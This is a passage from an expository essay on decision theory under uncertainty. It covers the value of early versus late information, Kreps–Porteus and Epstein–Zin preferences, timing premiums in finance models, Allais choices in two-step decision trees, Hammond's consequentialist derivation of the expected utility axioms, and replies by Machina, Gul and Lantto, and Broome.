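| First spending | 25 or 75 | 31.7 |
| Later spending | 25 or 75 | 18.3 or 118.3 |
| Expected utility | 7.536 | 7.296 |
| Equivalent sure wealth | 86.6 | 76.8 |

The odds over wealth are the same in both columns. If one function v of wealth represented all her choices, v(86.6) and v(76.8) would both have to equal ½v(50) + ½v(150), but she prefers 86.6 to 76.8. The two amounts differ because she can use the result only if she learns it before deciding how much to save. She would pay up to about 8.35, whichever way the coin fell, to have it land early, because having 41.65 or 141.65 and learning which in time is as good to her as having 50 or 150 and learning which too late.

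Jan Mossin (1969), Jacques Drèze and Franco Modigliani (1972), and Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser (1972) wrote about such cases. Faria credits them in his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Time, Hope, and Independence* (2016), and gives an example. Anna has £50 and a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning another £50. She would like a £50 steak tonight, but she needs £25 for tomorrow's dinner, which she refuses to miss. If the draw is before tonight's dinner, she can order the steak if she wins. If the draw is tomorrow, she has to eat for £25 tonight, and the ticket is worth much less to her even if she isn't particularly averse to risk.

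### Mixing makes a late gamble worse

The utility function v(w) = 2 ln(w/2) represents the saver's preferences among gambles with early results, but no utility function represents the saver's preferences among gambles with late results, because those preferences violate independence. Fitting a separate utility function to each kind of gamble therefore does not make the theorem apply to both.

She is indifferent between the late gamble and its sure equivalent of 76.8, so by independence a half-half mixture of the two should be exactly as good as either. If a second coin decides which of them she gets, and she sees neither coin until she has done her first spending, her wealth is 50 with probability ¼, 150 with probability ¼, and 76.8 with probability ½. She does best by spending about 34.0 first, which gives her an expected utility of about 7.286. The gamble and the sure amount each gave 7.296,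 so she likes the mixture less than either and would trade it for a sure 76.4.

She would spend 38.4 first if she had the sure amount and 31.7 if she had the gamble. With the mixture, she has to choose one amount before she knows which she has, and the 34.0 she chooses is not the best amount for either. If she saw the second coin before spending, she could spend 38.4 or 31.7 depending on the result, and the mixture would be worth 7.296 after all.

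The same thing happens with other gambles. For any fixed first spending c, her expected utility is an average weighted by the probabilities, so its graph against the probabilities is a straight line. When she picks the best c for each gamble, she picks the highest of these lines at that point, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines never bends downward. The value of a mixture is therefore never above the average of the values of its parts, and it is below that average whenever the best c differs between the parts. Economists call her ranking of wealth gambles an induced preference, because it comes from her preferences about spending together with the choices she will make. Machina (1984) studied the properties of such rankings in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*.

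### Spending histories as outcomes

The usual repair is to define an outcome as a full spending history, which lists what the saver spends in each period. With early news, her plan gives her the history (25, 25) or (75, 75). With late news, it gives her (31.7, 18.3) or (31.7, 118.3). These are different lotteries, so she can value them differently, and the single function ln c₁ + ln c₂ ranks both. Independence also holds. A half-half mixture of her two best plans would have her spend 38.4 in the first period if the second coin gives her the sure amount, and 31.7 if it gives her the gamble. She cannot carry out that mixture if she has to spend before seeing the coin, so she faced a new problem with fewer plans open to her.

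This repair works in the saver's case, but it applies the theorem to preferences that are harder to observe. An economist who watches the saver accept and refuse gambles over money will see her violate independence. To show that she satisfies the axioms, he has to know when she learns each result and what she can still decide afterwards. He also needs her ranking of lotteries over fixed spending histories, but he can't observe her choosing among such lotteries because nobody sells them.

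Theorists still often assume that an agent makes a single choice at the start. In *Discounted Subjective Expected Utility in Continuous Time* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2026), for example, an agent ranks complete streams of outcomes, each specifying what the agent gets in every possible state of the world at every moment. The axioms yield discounted expected utility, but the agent chooses only at time zero, and the paper leaves later choices to future work.

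### News that changes no decision

Some people care about when they learn a result even if they can do nothing about it. In another of Faria's examples, Anna is on holiday and has left her car in a car park without checking the price. The price will be the same whenever she looks, and it will not affect anything else she does. She may still prefer to find out at the end, so that a high price doesn't spoil her holiday.

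Spending histories do not help here. Anna pays and spends the same either way, so the two options give the same histories with the same odds, and an agent that satisfied the axioms over histories would have to be indifferent between them.

Her wish to wait also shows that she isn't secretly planning. Usable news can't harm an agent like the saver, since she can always ignore it and follow the plan she would have followed without it. A hidden planning problem can therefore explain why someone prefers early news, but not why someone prefers late news. Someone can prefer late news because they enjoy hoping or want to put off bad news. Field studies have found that many people choose not to learn the results of medical tests, even though the results would be useful to them.

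### Temporal lotteries and the recursive formula

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents that care about when uncertainty resolves. They replaced ordinary lotteries with temporal lotteries, which specify this timing as well as the odds. With two dates, a temporal lottery is a lottery at date 0 over pairs, each with a payoff at date 0 and another lottery at date 1.

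In their example, an agent receives 5 at date 0 and either 0 or 10 at date 1, depending on a coin toss. If the coin is tossed at date 0, she faces an even chance of "5 now, then 0 for sure" and "5 now, then 10 for sure". If it is tossed at date 1, she is certain to get "5 now, then an even chance of 0 or 10". The final odds are the same, but the temporal lotteries differ, so she may prefer one to the other.

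The agent's preferences among the lotteries it faces at each single date satisfy the usual axioms, so a formula that works backward from the last date gives the value of a temporal lottery. Let z₀ and z₁ be the payoffs at the two dates.

1. At date 1, the value is γ = E[U(z₀, z₁)], where U is an ordinary utility function of both payoffs and E is the average, weighted by the odds that remain at date 1.
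2. At date 0, the value is E[u₀(z₀, γ)], where u₀ increases with γ and the average covers whatever the agent will learn at date 0.

Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which u₀ is linear in γ. Curvature in u₀ makes the agent prefer early or late news. In the coin example, let U = √(z₀ + z₁) and u₀ = γ². If the coin lands at date 0, γ is either √5 or √15, so u₀ is either 5 or 15, with an average of 10. If the coin lands at date 1, γ is the average of √5 and √15, about 3.055, so u₀ is about 9.33. The agent therefore prefers the early toss and would give up as much as 0.67 units of payoff to get it.

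The early toss is worth more here because its value is the average of the squares, which is larger than the square of the average, the value of the late toss. An agent prefers early news when u₀ curves upward, as the square does, and late news when u₀ curves downward, as it does for Anna at the car park. With u₀ = √γ, for instance, the late toss is worth 1.748 and the early toss 1.732.

### Consistency without reduction

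Unlike Strotz's impatient planner, the agent who likes early news never reverses her plans. At date 1, she prefers the available option with the highest γ. Because u₀ increases with γ, she already preferred that option at date 0, and she can plan by working backward from the end. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extended the theory to rank whole strategies in sequential decision problems.

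She violates reduction of compound lotteries across dates. Suppose someone offers her a sure 4.5 at date 1 in place of the toss, which brings her total to 9.5. She prefers the early toss, worth 10, to the sure amount, and the sure amount to the late toss, worth 9.33. An observer who recorded only payoffs and final odds would treat the two tosses as the same gamble, and would conclude that she both prefers it to the sure amount and ranks it below the sure amount. As Kreps and Porteus pointed out, no single utility function on the payoffs can represent this. She doesn't reverse a plan, however, because the early toss is no longer available by date 1.

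Faria uses a result of McClennen's that derives independence in decision trees from dynamic consistency, a reduction condition for plans, and a rule that later choices depend only on what can still happen. She finds that the Kreps–Porteus agent violates only the reduction condition, and argues that this is the right condition to give up when time passes between the steps and the agent cares about what happens in the meantime.

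An agent who gives up reduction can prefer a plan that leaves her with less however the coin lands. Suppose she pays 0.5 to move the toss from date 1 to date 0. Her total is then 4.5 or 14.5 instead of 5 or 15, but she still prefers the early toss, because it is worth 9.5 to her after the payment and the late toss is worth only 9.33. Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, rule out this preference with a principle they call ordinal dominance, which says that if one plan gives at least as good a stream of spending as another in every state of the world, the agent should like it at least as much. They draw a parallel between this principle and reduction, and show that ordinal dominance, together with consistent preferences over time and some less critical axioms, implies expected utility.

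So departing from expected utility in this setting requires weakening either dominance or consistency. Kreps and Porteus kept consistency, while Chew and Epstein weakened it, so their agent may not follow its original plan. They modelled its choices as a game between its selves at different dates, in which each self takes the behaviour of later selves as given, as the sophisticated Ulysses does. Chew and Epstein knew of no evidence that bore directly on which principle to give up. Whether the buyer of early news is irrational depends on whether she values knowing sooner for its own sake. If she does, the spending streams leave out part of what she gets.

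The choice also affects how economists model saving. The curve of the logarithm in the saver's utility function determines both how much she dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven spending, although these are separate traits. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019) write in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* that no existing model can in general separate the two traits while also keeping the consumer's choices consistent over time and leaving her indifferent to when she receives news. They looked for special conditions under which all three can hold when a consumer chooses how much to spend and which assets to buy. In a later version (2026), they add that departures of a reasonable size from their sufficient conditions can lead to surprisingly small inconsistencies.

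### Pope and Selten's objection

Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, call temporal lotteries a path-breaking idea but object to the axioms that Kreps and Porteus impose on them. They describe a choice by a probability distribution over outcomes and a resolution time τ, when the agent learns the outcome. They argue that τ should matter less and less as an outcome approaches certainty, because the agent has almost nothing left to learn. They call this the limit property.

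They then consider utility functions with what they call the modified expectation property. Each outcome x gets a number u(x, τ), where τ is the time when the agent learns the outcome, and the value of a choice is the probability-weighted average of these numbers. As the probability of x approaches one, the average approaches u(x, τ), so the limit property requires u(x, τ) to be the same for every τ. But if this is true of every outcome, the value of a choice never depends on when the agent learns the outcome.

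The proof is correct, but it is less clear that it applies to Kreps and Porteus. Pope and Selten say that the Kreps–Porteus utility has the modified expectation property, but the coin example shows that it does not. When the result is certain, the totals 5 and 15 are worth 5 and 15 whatever the date. If the value of a late gamble were the average of these numbers, the late toss would be worth 10, but it is worth 9.33. The formula also fits the limit property, since the advantage of the early toss shrinks from 0.67 to about 0.027 as the chance of winning the 10 rises from 50% to 99%, and it disappears at certainty.

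The argument does count against another way of handling the car park, writing the date of learning into the outcome and otherwise keeping the theorem. The outcomes become "a high price, learned on Monday" and "a high price, learned on Friday", each with its own utility. This is the modified expectation property, so the dates still matter when Anna is practically certain of the price. Faria opposes the same repair for other reasons. She raises the problem of impossible lotteries, which also arose with the thrill of gambling, and argues that longer descriptions of outcomes make it harder to explain and predict what people do. A curve u₀ estimated from one coin toss helps predict how the agent will treat the next, whereas a label added to one outcome doesn't help predict how the agent will treat another.

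Pope and Selten also object to applying independence within a single date. They distinguish satisfactions that come from an outcome whatever its probability, such as having a million dollars, from those that depend on not yet knowing the outcome, such as hoping for the million. Someone might pay $2 for a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million mainly for the hope, and want the draw to take place as late as possible. The Kreps–Porteus formula can represent her wish for a late draw. But it ranks late gambles by γ, which rises by the same amount with each extra millionth of a chance. If her first ticket is worth $2 to her, the formula implies that a second should be worth nearly as much, yet one ticket may be all she needs to hope. Pope and Selten would rather analyse all the satisfactions in each concrete situation than look for better axioms. Their approach fits the ticket buyer better, but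 it provides no general formula that could turn out to be wrong.

### The price of early news

Kreps–Porteus preferences are widely used in finance, in a version due to Epstein and Zin. An agent with spending cₜ at date t has utility Uₜ given by

Uₜ^ρ = (1 − β)cₜ^ρ + β(E[Uₜ₊₁^α])^(ρ/α),

where β is the weight on the future. Here α sets the agent's relative risk aversion, 1 − α, which is how strongly it dislikes gambles over a given proportion of its wealth. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how readily it moves spending from one date to another. The formula separates the two traits that the logarithm ties together, but it also implies an attitude to news. The agent prefers early news exactly when its risk aversion is greater than one divided by its elasticity. For the saver with logarithmic utility, both numbers are 1. She would give up 11.3% of her wealth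 for early news she could use, which is the fall from 86.6 to 76.8, and nothing for news she couldn't.

Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, calculated how much the agents in well-known financial models would pay to learn their future spending early. Each agent faces uncertain spending for the rest of its life. It can learn all of it next month if it gives up a fixed fraction of its spending now and in every later period, but it can't use what it learns to change its spending. The timing premium is the largest fraction it would give up.

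Their main case is the long-run risks model of Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, who wanted to explain, among other things, why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. In this model, shocks to the growth of spending fade slowly, so a small shock today changes spending far into the future. When the elasticity is 1 and volatility is constant, the premium is

1 − exp[−½(R − 1) × β²σ²/(1 − β²) × (1 + φ²β²/(1 − βa)²)],

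where R is risk aversion, σ the monthly volatility of spending growth, φ the relative size of the lasting shocks, and a the share of such a shock that survives each month. Bansal and Yaron's values are β = 0.998, σ = 0.0078, φ = 0.044 and a = 0.979. With R = 10, the agent would give up 27% of its spending for life. Without the lasting shocks (φ = 0), the same formula gives only 6.6%.

Epstein and colleagues also calculated what each agent would pay to remove the risk and receive the average spending for certain. The last three rows of the table come from models, based on work by Robert Barro and Jessica Wachter, in which rare disasters sharply reduce spending.

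| Model of spending | Risk aversion | Elasticity | Pays for early news | Pays to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting shocks, constant volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 29% | 56% |
| Lasting shocks, changing volatility | 7.5 | 1.5 | 24% | 48% |
| Lasting shocks, changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% | 57% |
| Disasters with a constant probability (Barro) | 4 | 2 | 18% | 29% |
| Disasters with a changing probability (Wachter) | 3 | 1 | 42% | 65% |
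| Wachter's model with the probability held constant | 3 | 1 | 22% | 46% |

In the first three rows, learning about the risk next month is worth about half as much as never facing it. Epstein and colleagues find such premiums implausible, and ask why anyone would give up a quarter of her spending for information she can't use. They admit this is a subjective judgement. They knew of no market or experimental evidence on the size of the premium. The few experiments they had found tested only whether people prefer early or late results. *Temporal Risk Resolution* reports two experiments that could help fill this gap. People chose between lotteries that paid out on the same future date but resolved either now or later. The researchers inferred the strength of people's preference from matching probabilities, the odds at which the two lotteries became equally attractive.

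Epstein and colleagues considered two ways to defend the premiums. One, suggested by Kreps and Porteus, is that the agent may have a planning problem that the model leaves out, which would make the news useful, as it is for the saver. Epstein and colleagues find this plausible in theory but want a concrete story that could produce such large premiums. The other is anxiety, which they argue doesn't fit the recursive formula. Anxiety is worse the longer one has to wait, so an anxious agent's willingness to bear a given risk would change as the date of the result approached. The agent would then be dynamically inconsistent, which the formula rules out.

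Choosing an elasticity close to one divided by risk aversion also makes the premium small. If spending growth is independent from month to month, an agent with a risk aversion of 10 pays 9.5% for early news when its elasticity is 1.5, and nothing when its elasticity is 0.1. But in Bansal and Yaron's model, an elasticity below 1 makes the interest rate on safe assets too high or too volatile to match the data. Replacing expected utility within each date does not reduce the premium. When Epstein and colleagues gave the agent an extra aversion to disappointing results, but kept its attitude to one-month gambles the same, the premium for independent monthly growth roughly doubled.

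## The Allais choices played out in two steps

The saver violated independence in her choices over money because she needed to plan her spending. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices that lead many people to violate independence even when they have nothing to plan. In one version, a host draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and a contestant chooses between Safe 1 and Risky 1, then between Safe 2 and Risky 2.

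| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| Risky 1 | $2500 | nothing | $2400 |
| Safe 2 | $2400 | $2400 | nothing |
| Risky 2 | $2500 | nothing | nothing |

In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between gambles with these amounts. More than 80% preferred Safe 1 to Risky 1, and more than 80% preferred Risky 2 to Safe 2. An extra 1% chance of getting nothing seems serious to someone who could have $2400 for certain, but it hardly matters to someone who already has a 66% chance of getting nothing.

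Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options of each pair, so by independence they should not affect the choice. On the other 34 tickets, both pairs offer $2400 for sure against a 33-in-34 chance of $2500. The contestant should therefore choose the safe option in both pairs or the risky option in both. No utility function fits the popular choice of Safe 1 and Risky 2. With u(0) = 0, preferring Safe 1 requires 0.34u(2400) > 0.33u(2500), and preferring Risky 2 requires the reverse inequality.

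Other rules do fit the popular choices. Suppose the contestant values a gamble at an amount V, the average of its results when every result below V counts double. (This is a simple case of the economist Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion.) Risky 1 is then worth (0.33 × 2500 + 0.66 × 2400)/(0.99 + 2 × 0.01), or about $2385, which is less than the $2400 from Safe 1. Risky 2 is worth 825/1.67, or about $494.0, and Safe 2 is worth 816/1.66, or about $491.6. The contestant makes both popular choices, and his preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, violating only independence.

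### The rich tree and the poor tree

Now suppose the host first announces whether the ticket's number is from 35 to 100. If it is, the game ends, paying $2400 in the rich tree and nothing in the poor tree. Otherwise, the contestant chooses between $2400 in cash and a 33-in-34 chance of $2500.

In the rich tree, a plan to take the cash has the same final odds as Safe 1, and a plan to take the gamble has the same odds as Risky 1. In the poor tree, the two plans match Safe 2 and Risky 2. Someone who makes the Allais choices therefore plans to take the cash in the rich tree and the gamble in the poor tree. But at the choice point, he has the same two options in both trees. If he prefers the cash, he abandons his plan in the poor tree, and if he prefers the gamble, he abandons his plan in the rich tree. If he is indifferent, he no longer prefers what he planned in either tree.

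The contestant who counts disappointing results double values the gamble at 82,500/35, or about $2357, so he takes the cash. He keeps to his plan in the rich tree but departs from it in the poor tree, where he ends up with a prospect he initially valued at $491.6 instead of one he valued at $494.0.

An extra option turns this into a mistake he can foresee. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, adds a sure alternative at the start of the tree, worth more than one plan and less than the other. Suppose the contestant can have $493 instead of entering the poor tree. A naive contestant turns it down because he expects to take the gamble, but when he reaches that choice he takes the cash. A sophisticated one accepts the $493 because he knows what he would do later. He would do better still by committing himself to the gamble, and would pay up to about $1.01 to be able to do so.

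If the $493 were not on offer, the contestant would pay up to $2.44 to choose before the host announces anything, even though hearing the announcement is free and leaves him with the same options. Unlike the saver, he can't rely on himself to ignore early news. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) lists this aversion to free information among the standard charges against people who violate independence, along with choosing dominated options and falling for money pumps.

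Besides a breach of independence, the argument assumes reduction, meaning that the contestant values a plan the same as the one-step gamble with the same final odds. It also assumes that the contestant makes the same choice between the cash and the gamble in both trees. This follows from consequentialism, the principle that a later choice depends only on what can still happen, not on past risks or options. Etchart-Vincent states the general result that, for an agent with complete, transitive and continuous preferences who satisfies reduction and consequentialism, dynamic consistency holds if and only if independence does. Someone who wants to keep the Allais choices must therefore give up reduction, consequentialism or dynamic consistency.

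### Hammond's derivation of the axioms

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, used decision trees to derive the axioms themselves. He started from a rule of behaviour that picks one or more acceptable options at every choice point, and placed three conditions on that rule.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite decision tree that one can build from the given consequences.
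- Consistency in subtrees: the rule recommends the same behaviour at a choice point whether the agent treats the rest of the tree as a new problem or as part of the original one.
- Dependence on consequences alone: if two trees make the same set of consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever shape the trees have.

Hammond's labels for these conditions can be misleading. He uses "dynamic consistency" for consistency in subtrees, which is close to what most later authors call consequentialism. Even the naive addict satisfies it, because she behaves the same way at the later choice point in the subtree as in the full tree. He uses "consequentialism" for the last condition, which is much stronger. It implies that an agent who moves step by step gets the same results as one who chooses a complete plan at the start, so it includes both reduction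 and dynamic consistency in their usual senses.

The derivation begins without chance events. Let F be the set of available consequences and C(F) the set of acceptable ones. A consequence a is at least as good as b if a is acceptable when only a and b are available. C(F) is never empty, so this ranking is complete.

Suppose a is acceptable in a larger set F that also contains b. Consider a tree in which the agent can either take any member of F other than a and b at once, or move on to a later choice between a and b. The tree offers the same consequences as F, so a must be an acceptable result of it. The agent must therefore be willing to move on and then pick a, and consistency in subtrees implies that a is acceptable when only a and b are available. If b is also acceptable in that pair, the agent may move on and pick b instead, so b is acceptable in F.

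Transitivity follows. Suppose a is at least as good as b, b is at least as good as c, and all three are available. The rule accepts at least one of them. If it accepts c, it must also accept b, and if it accepts b, it must also accept a. So it always accepts a, which means a is at least as good as c.

To derive independence, Hammond adds a chance event with known odds. With probability α, the agent reaches a choice between lotteries L and M, and otherwise it gets lottery N. Consistency in subtrees implies that the agent is willing to pick L at the choice point exactly when L is at least as good as M. The whole tree offers the lotteries αL + (1 − α)N and αM + (1 − α)N. Since the tree's shape is irrelevant, the agent ranks these two the same way as L and M. The rich and poor trees are both cases with α = 0.34, where N pays $2400 in the rich tree and nothing in the poor one.

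The conditions are slightly too strong. If α is zero, both mixtures are just N, so the agent is indifferent between them and, by the same reasoning, between L and M. Since L and M could be any lotteries, the agent would be indifferent among all lotteries. Hammond offers three ways to avoid this conclusion: cutting off branches with zero probability, requiring consistency only in subtrees that the agent has a positive chance of reaching, or replacing zero with infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

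This still allows agents without a utility function. Suppose someone always chooses the lottery with the lowest chance of nothing, and compares average winnings only when those chances are equal. Her ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, but it can't be represented by assigning fixed numbers to the outcomes and averaging them. Hammond excludes her by requiring continuous behaviour, which means that an option that stays acceptable as the odds in a tree approach some values must still be acceptable when they reach those values. Suppose she can choose between a lottery with an enormous prize and an alternative with exactly a 10% chance of nothing. She takes the alternative as long as the first lottery's chance of nothing is even slightly above 10%, but rejects it when the two chances are equal, which violates the condition. With this fourth condition, the agent must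 maximize expected utility.

Hammond does not think the result captures all of rationality. Someone who consistently pursues an absurd goal satisfies every condition, so he concludes that rationality in this sense is little more than consistency. In a later version, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he derives completeness, transitivity, independence and a principle for uncertain events from a requirement he calls prerationality.

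The derivation of completeness does not show that an agent can compare every pair of options. An agent that cannot compare two options may pick one arbitrarily, and the rule will then count both as acceptable, as if the agent found them equally good. Anthony DiGiovanni makes a related objection in a discussion of Grilo's summary of the 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026). He accepts that we can describe the agent's behaviour as if it followed a complete ranking, but denies that this obliges the agent to have one when it deliberates.

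### Machina's mother and her coin

The argument relies most on the condition that choices depend on consequences alone, which is also the condition that critics of expected utility have the least reason to accept. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replies that arguments of this kind are circular. Someone who violates independence cares about how the possible results of a gamble relate to each other. If the contestant must ignore the 66% risk once it has passed, he must treat the remaining part of the gamble as separate from that risk, which he refused to do when he made the Allais choices.

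Machina's agent therefore takes a risk into account even after he has run it. He feels that the risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of having become irrelevant (quoted in Gul and Lantto, 1990, *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*). At the choice point in the poor tree, such a contestant compares Safe 2 with Risky 2, so he takes the gamble as planned. In the rich tree, he compares Safe 1 with Risky 1 and takes the cash. He never departs from his plan, so nobody can exploit him with the $493 offer.

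In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. This violates independence, which implies that the toss is exactly as good as either result. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, which is the choice she now faces, and asks her to toss again.

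If the mother followed consequentialism, she would have to agree to another toss every time the coin landed. Most people would expect her to refuse because Benjamin has already had his chance. Her refusal also made the toss fair. If she allowed Benjamin a second toss when he lost the first, his chance of the treat would rise from ½ to ¾, and if she let him toss until he won, it would rise to 1.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain preferences like hers by supposing that chances have value in themselves, and that each further increase in a chance adds less value. A half chance of the treat is then worth more than half as much as the treat. If a chance p is worth √p to a child, tossing the coin has a total value of √½ + √½, or about 1.41, while giving the treat to Abigail has a total value of 1 + 0 = 1. They argue that it can be rational to value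 chances this way, and that doing so can justify violating both reduction and consequentialism in the right circumstances.

The mother's case is easier to accept than the contestant's. The toss settled a claim that Benjamin had on her, and that still matters when she hands over the treat. The contestant in the poor tree only escaped a 66% risk of losing, which involved no claim between people.

He also has to decide how far back to go when calculating his chance of reaching the choice point. Suppose the game pays nothing if he doesn't reach it. Under his rule, he takes the gamble if his chance of reaching it was below 6/11, or about 55%, and the cash if it was above that. If the game gave him an 80% chance, he should take the cash. But if he also counts the 50% chance he had of being picked for the game, the combined chance was 40%, and he should take the gamble. Hammond raises a similar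 objection to agents who have to remember options they have passed up. If those options matter, the decision tree the agent faces may be only part of the one it needs to consider.

### Keeping the plan, or giving up reduction

Edward McClennen's resolute chooser also takes the gamble in the poor tree, but he does so because it was part of his plan, whereas Machina's agent prefers the gamble when he gets there because he still counts the earlier risk. The resolute chooser gets the prospect worth $494.0 without paying anyone to bind him to his plan, while the sophisticated chooser has to accept a less valuable one.

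This is a better case for resolve than Ulysses at the island, since the contestant's tastes haven't changed. He ranks gambles by the same rule at both times. But when the moment comes, sticking to the plan means giving up $2400 in cash for a gamble that he now values at $2357 by that rule, and the plan's advantage at the start was only $2.44. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think that rationality requires sophisticated choice. Etchart-Vincent calls sophisticated choice a second-best procedure because it can rule out the plan the agent likes most, although she finds it psychologically more realistic than resolve.

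The contestant can also keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency by giving up reduction. He works backward through the poor tree and replaces each option in the later choice with the amount it is worth to him at that point. The cash is worth $2400 and the gamble $2357. At the start, a 34% chance of $2400 is worth $491.6 and a 34% chance of $2357 is worth about $482.8, so he plans to take the cash and later takes it. If the host offers him Safe 2 and Risky 2 as one-step gambles, he still chooses Risky 2.

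Kreps and Porteus also kept plans consistent by working backward, although here the contestant need not care whether he hears the result sooner or later. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) examines a further problem with this method. Someone who finds a family of rules convincing at each step should want his ranking of complete plans to belong to the same family. Sarin and Wakker show that for rules like the contestant's, this is possible only if he departs from expected utility in at most one step of the tree. They find a looser restriction for a model of choice with unknown odds.

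### How much of consequentialism to keep

Gul and Lantto look for a compromise between Hammond and Machina. They grant that the agent may rank complete plans by their final odds and stick to the best one, even if this makes past risks matter. But they think past risks should not matter when they have made no difference to what the agent can get. Suppose an option was among the best available at the start, and the agent reaches a choice point where that option is still available and nothing new is. The agent cannot be disappointed, since it can still choose that option, or elated, since it has gained no new ones. So the option should still be among the best. Gul and Lantto call this condition weak consequentialism.

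The condition allows the Allais choices. At the choice point in the poor tree, the contestant can have $2400 for sure, which no plan offered him at the start, so weak consequentialism allows him to take the gamble. The condition does not allow the mother's choices. Her best option at the start was to toss the coin. After Abigail wins, the mother can toss again or give Abigail the treat. Both options were available before, so tossing must still be among the best. Gul and Lantto acknowledge the example in a footnote, but think it depends on fairness and may be less relevant to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

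They prove that an agent with continuous preferences that prefers better odds of more money satisfies weak consequentialism exactly when its preferences satisfy betweenness. Betweenness means that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between each of them and any mixture of the two. The contestant's rule satisfies betweenness, but the mother violates it because she prefers the coin toss to both of its results.

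Betweenness is also equivalent to a condition on how complicated planning can get. Suppose a commuter finds two plans equally good and better than any others. She could drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If she can decide what to do in the rain separately from what to do in the sun, then a plan to drive in the rain and walk in the sun must be just as good. Gul and Lantto conclude that a reasonable theory of choice over time should consider only preferences that satisfy betweenness.

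The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld thought this still gave up too much. In 1988, he compared theories that drop independence with theories that drop ordering, the requirement that the agent rank all options completely and transitively. He argued that an agent that keeps ordering but drops independence gets into trouble when it swaps one option for another that will be just as good when the agent reaches it.

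The contestant has this problem even though he satisfies betweenness. Suppose he has a ticket for a 34% chance of $2358, and he values the ticket at about $483.0. For $11, a dealer offers to replace the $2358 with the gamble on $2500. He values the new ticket at about $494.0 before the fee, so he accepts. If the 34% event occurs, the dealer offers him the $2358 back in exchange for the gamble. He now values the gamble at $2357, so he accepts. If the event doesn't occur, he gets nothing from either ticket. In both cases he has paid $11 and received only what the original ticket would have given him.

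An agent that satisfies independence would never pay for the replacement. If it prefers $2358 to the gamble, it also prefers a 34% chance of $2358 to a 34% chance of the gamble. This holds even if the agent cannot rank every pair of options, which is why Seidenfeld thought it safer to give up ordering than independence.

But dropping completeness can also lead to bad results in decision trees. Hammond considers a group of two people that ranks one outcome above another only if both prefer it. Both prefer a to c, both prefer b to d, and they disagree about every other pair. The group first chooses whether to go on to a choice between a and d or to a choice between b and c. If it goes on to the choice between a and d, it can no longer get b, and it ranks neither above the other. It might end up with d, which both people like less than the b they could have had. It can avoid this only by remembering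 what it passed up, so it violates consequentialism too.

### Fairness and regret as part of the outcome

John Broome defends the axioms by redescribing the outcomes of the mother's choice. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, and the mother prefers the fair one. The coin toss is then not a mixture of the two unfair outcomes, so independence doesn't require her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and picking a child. She also has no reason to toss again, since handing over the treat now completes the fair outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general idea when it discusses Broome's defence of transitivity. If the context of a choice changes how the agent sees an option, the option's description should include that change. Otherwise, the context should not affect the agent's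 preference.

Regret can do the same for the contestant. Suppose he values money at face value, except that getting nothing after turning down a sure $2400 feels as bad as losing $1000. Risky 1 is then worth 825 + 1584 − 10 = 2399, so he prefers Safe 1. In the other pair he has no sure amount to turn down, so he prefers Risky 2, worth 825, to Safe 2, worth 816. He makes the Allais choices while maximizing expected utility.

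He is also dynamically consistent. To gamble in the poor tree, he has to turn down $2400 in cash, which he may regret. Planning to gamble is therefore worth 825 − 10 = 815, less than the 816 from planning to take the cash. At the choice point, the gamble is worth about 2397, less than the 2400 from the cash, so he still prefers the cash. The plan to gamble in the poor tree and Risky 2 have the same odds over money, but their outcomes differ because only the plan can lead to regret.

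Hammond can accept all of this. As Grilo notes, anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret and even the way the agent decides, belongs in the consequences. But this makes the conclusion much weaker, because if we can add anything to an outcome, we can defend any choice. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea can say that "tea instead of coffee" and "tea instead of milk" are different outcomes. With enough such distinctions, every sequence of behaviour fits some utility function.

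Broome answers that two descriptions count as different outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This rule allows outcomes to differ in fairness and excludes distinctions that nobody could have reason to care about. But then we need to know which preferences are rational before we can apply the axioms, so we can't use the axioms to decide which ones are. Redescription also brings back the problem of impossible lotteries, since the mother would have to rank a lottery in which "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is certain.

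Some redescriptions can still turn out to be wrong. If the contestant's only reason is regret, he should stop making the Allais choices when regret is impossible. Suppose the money goes to a charity he supports, and he knows he will never find out how much it received. If he still prefers Safe 1 and Risky 2, his choices need some other explanation.

### Geometric rationality

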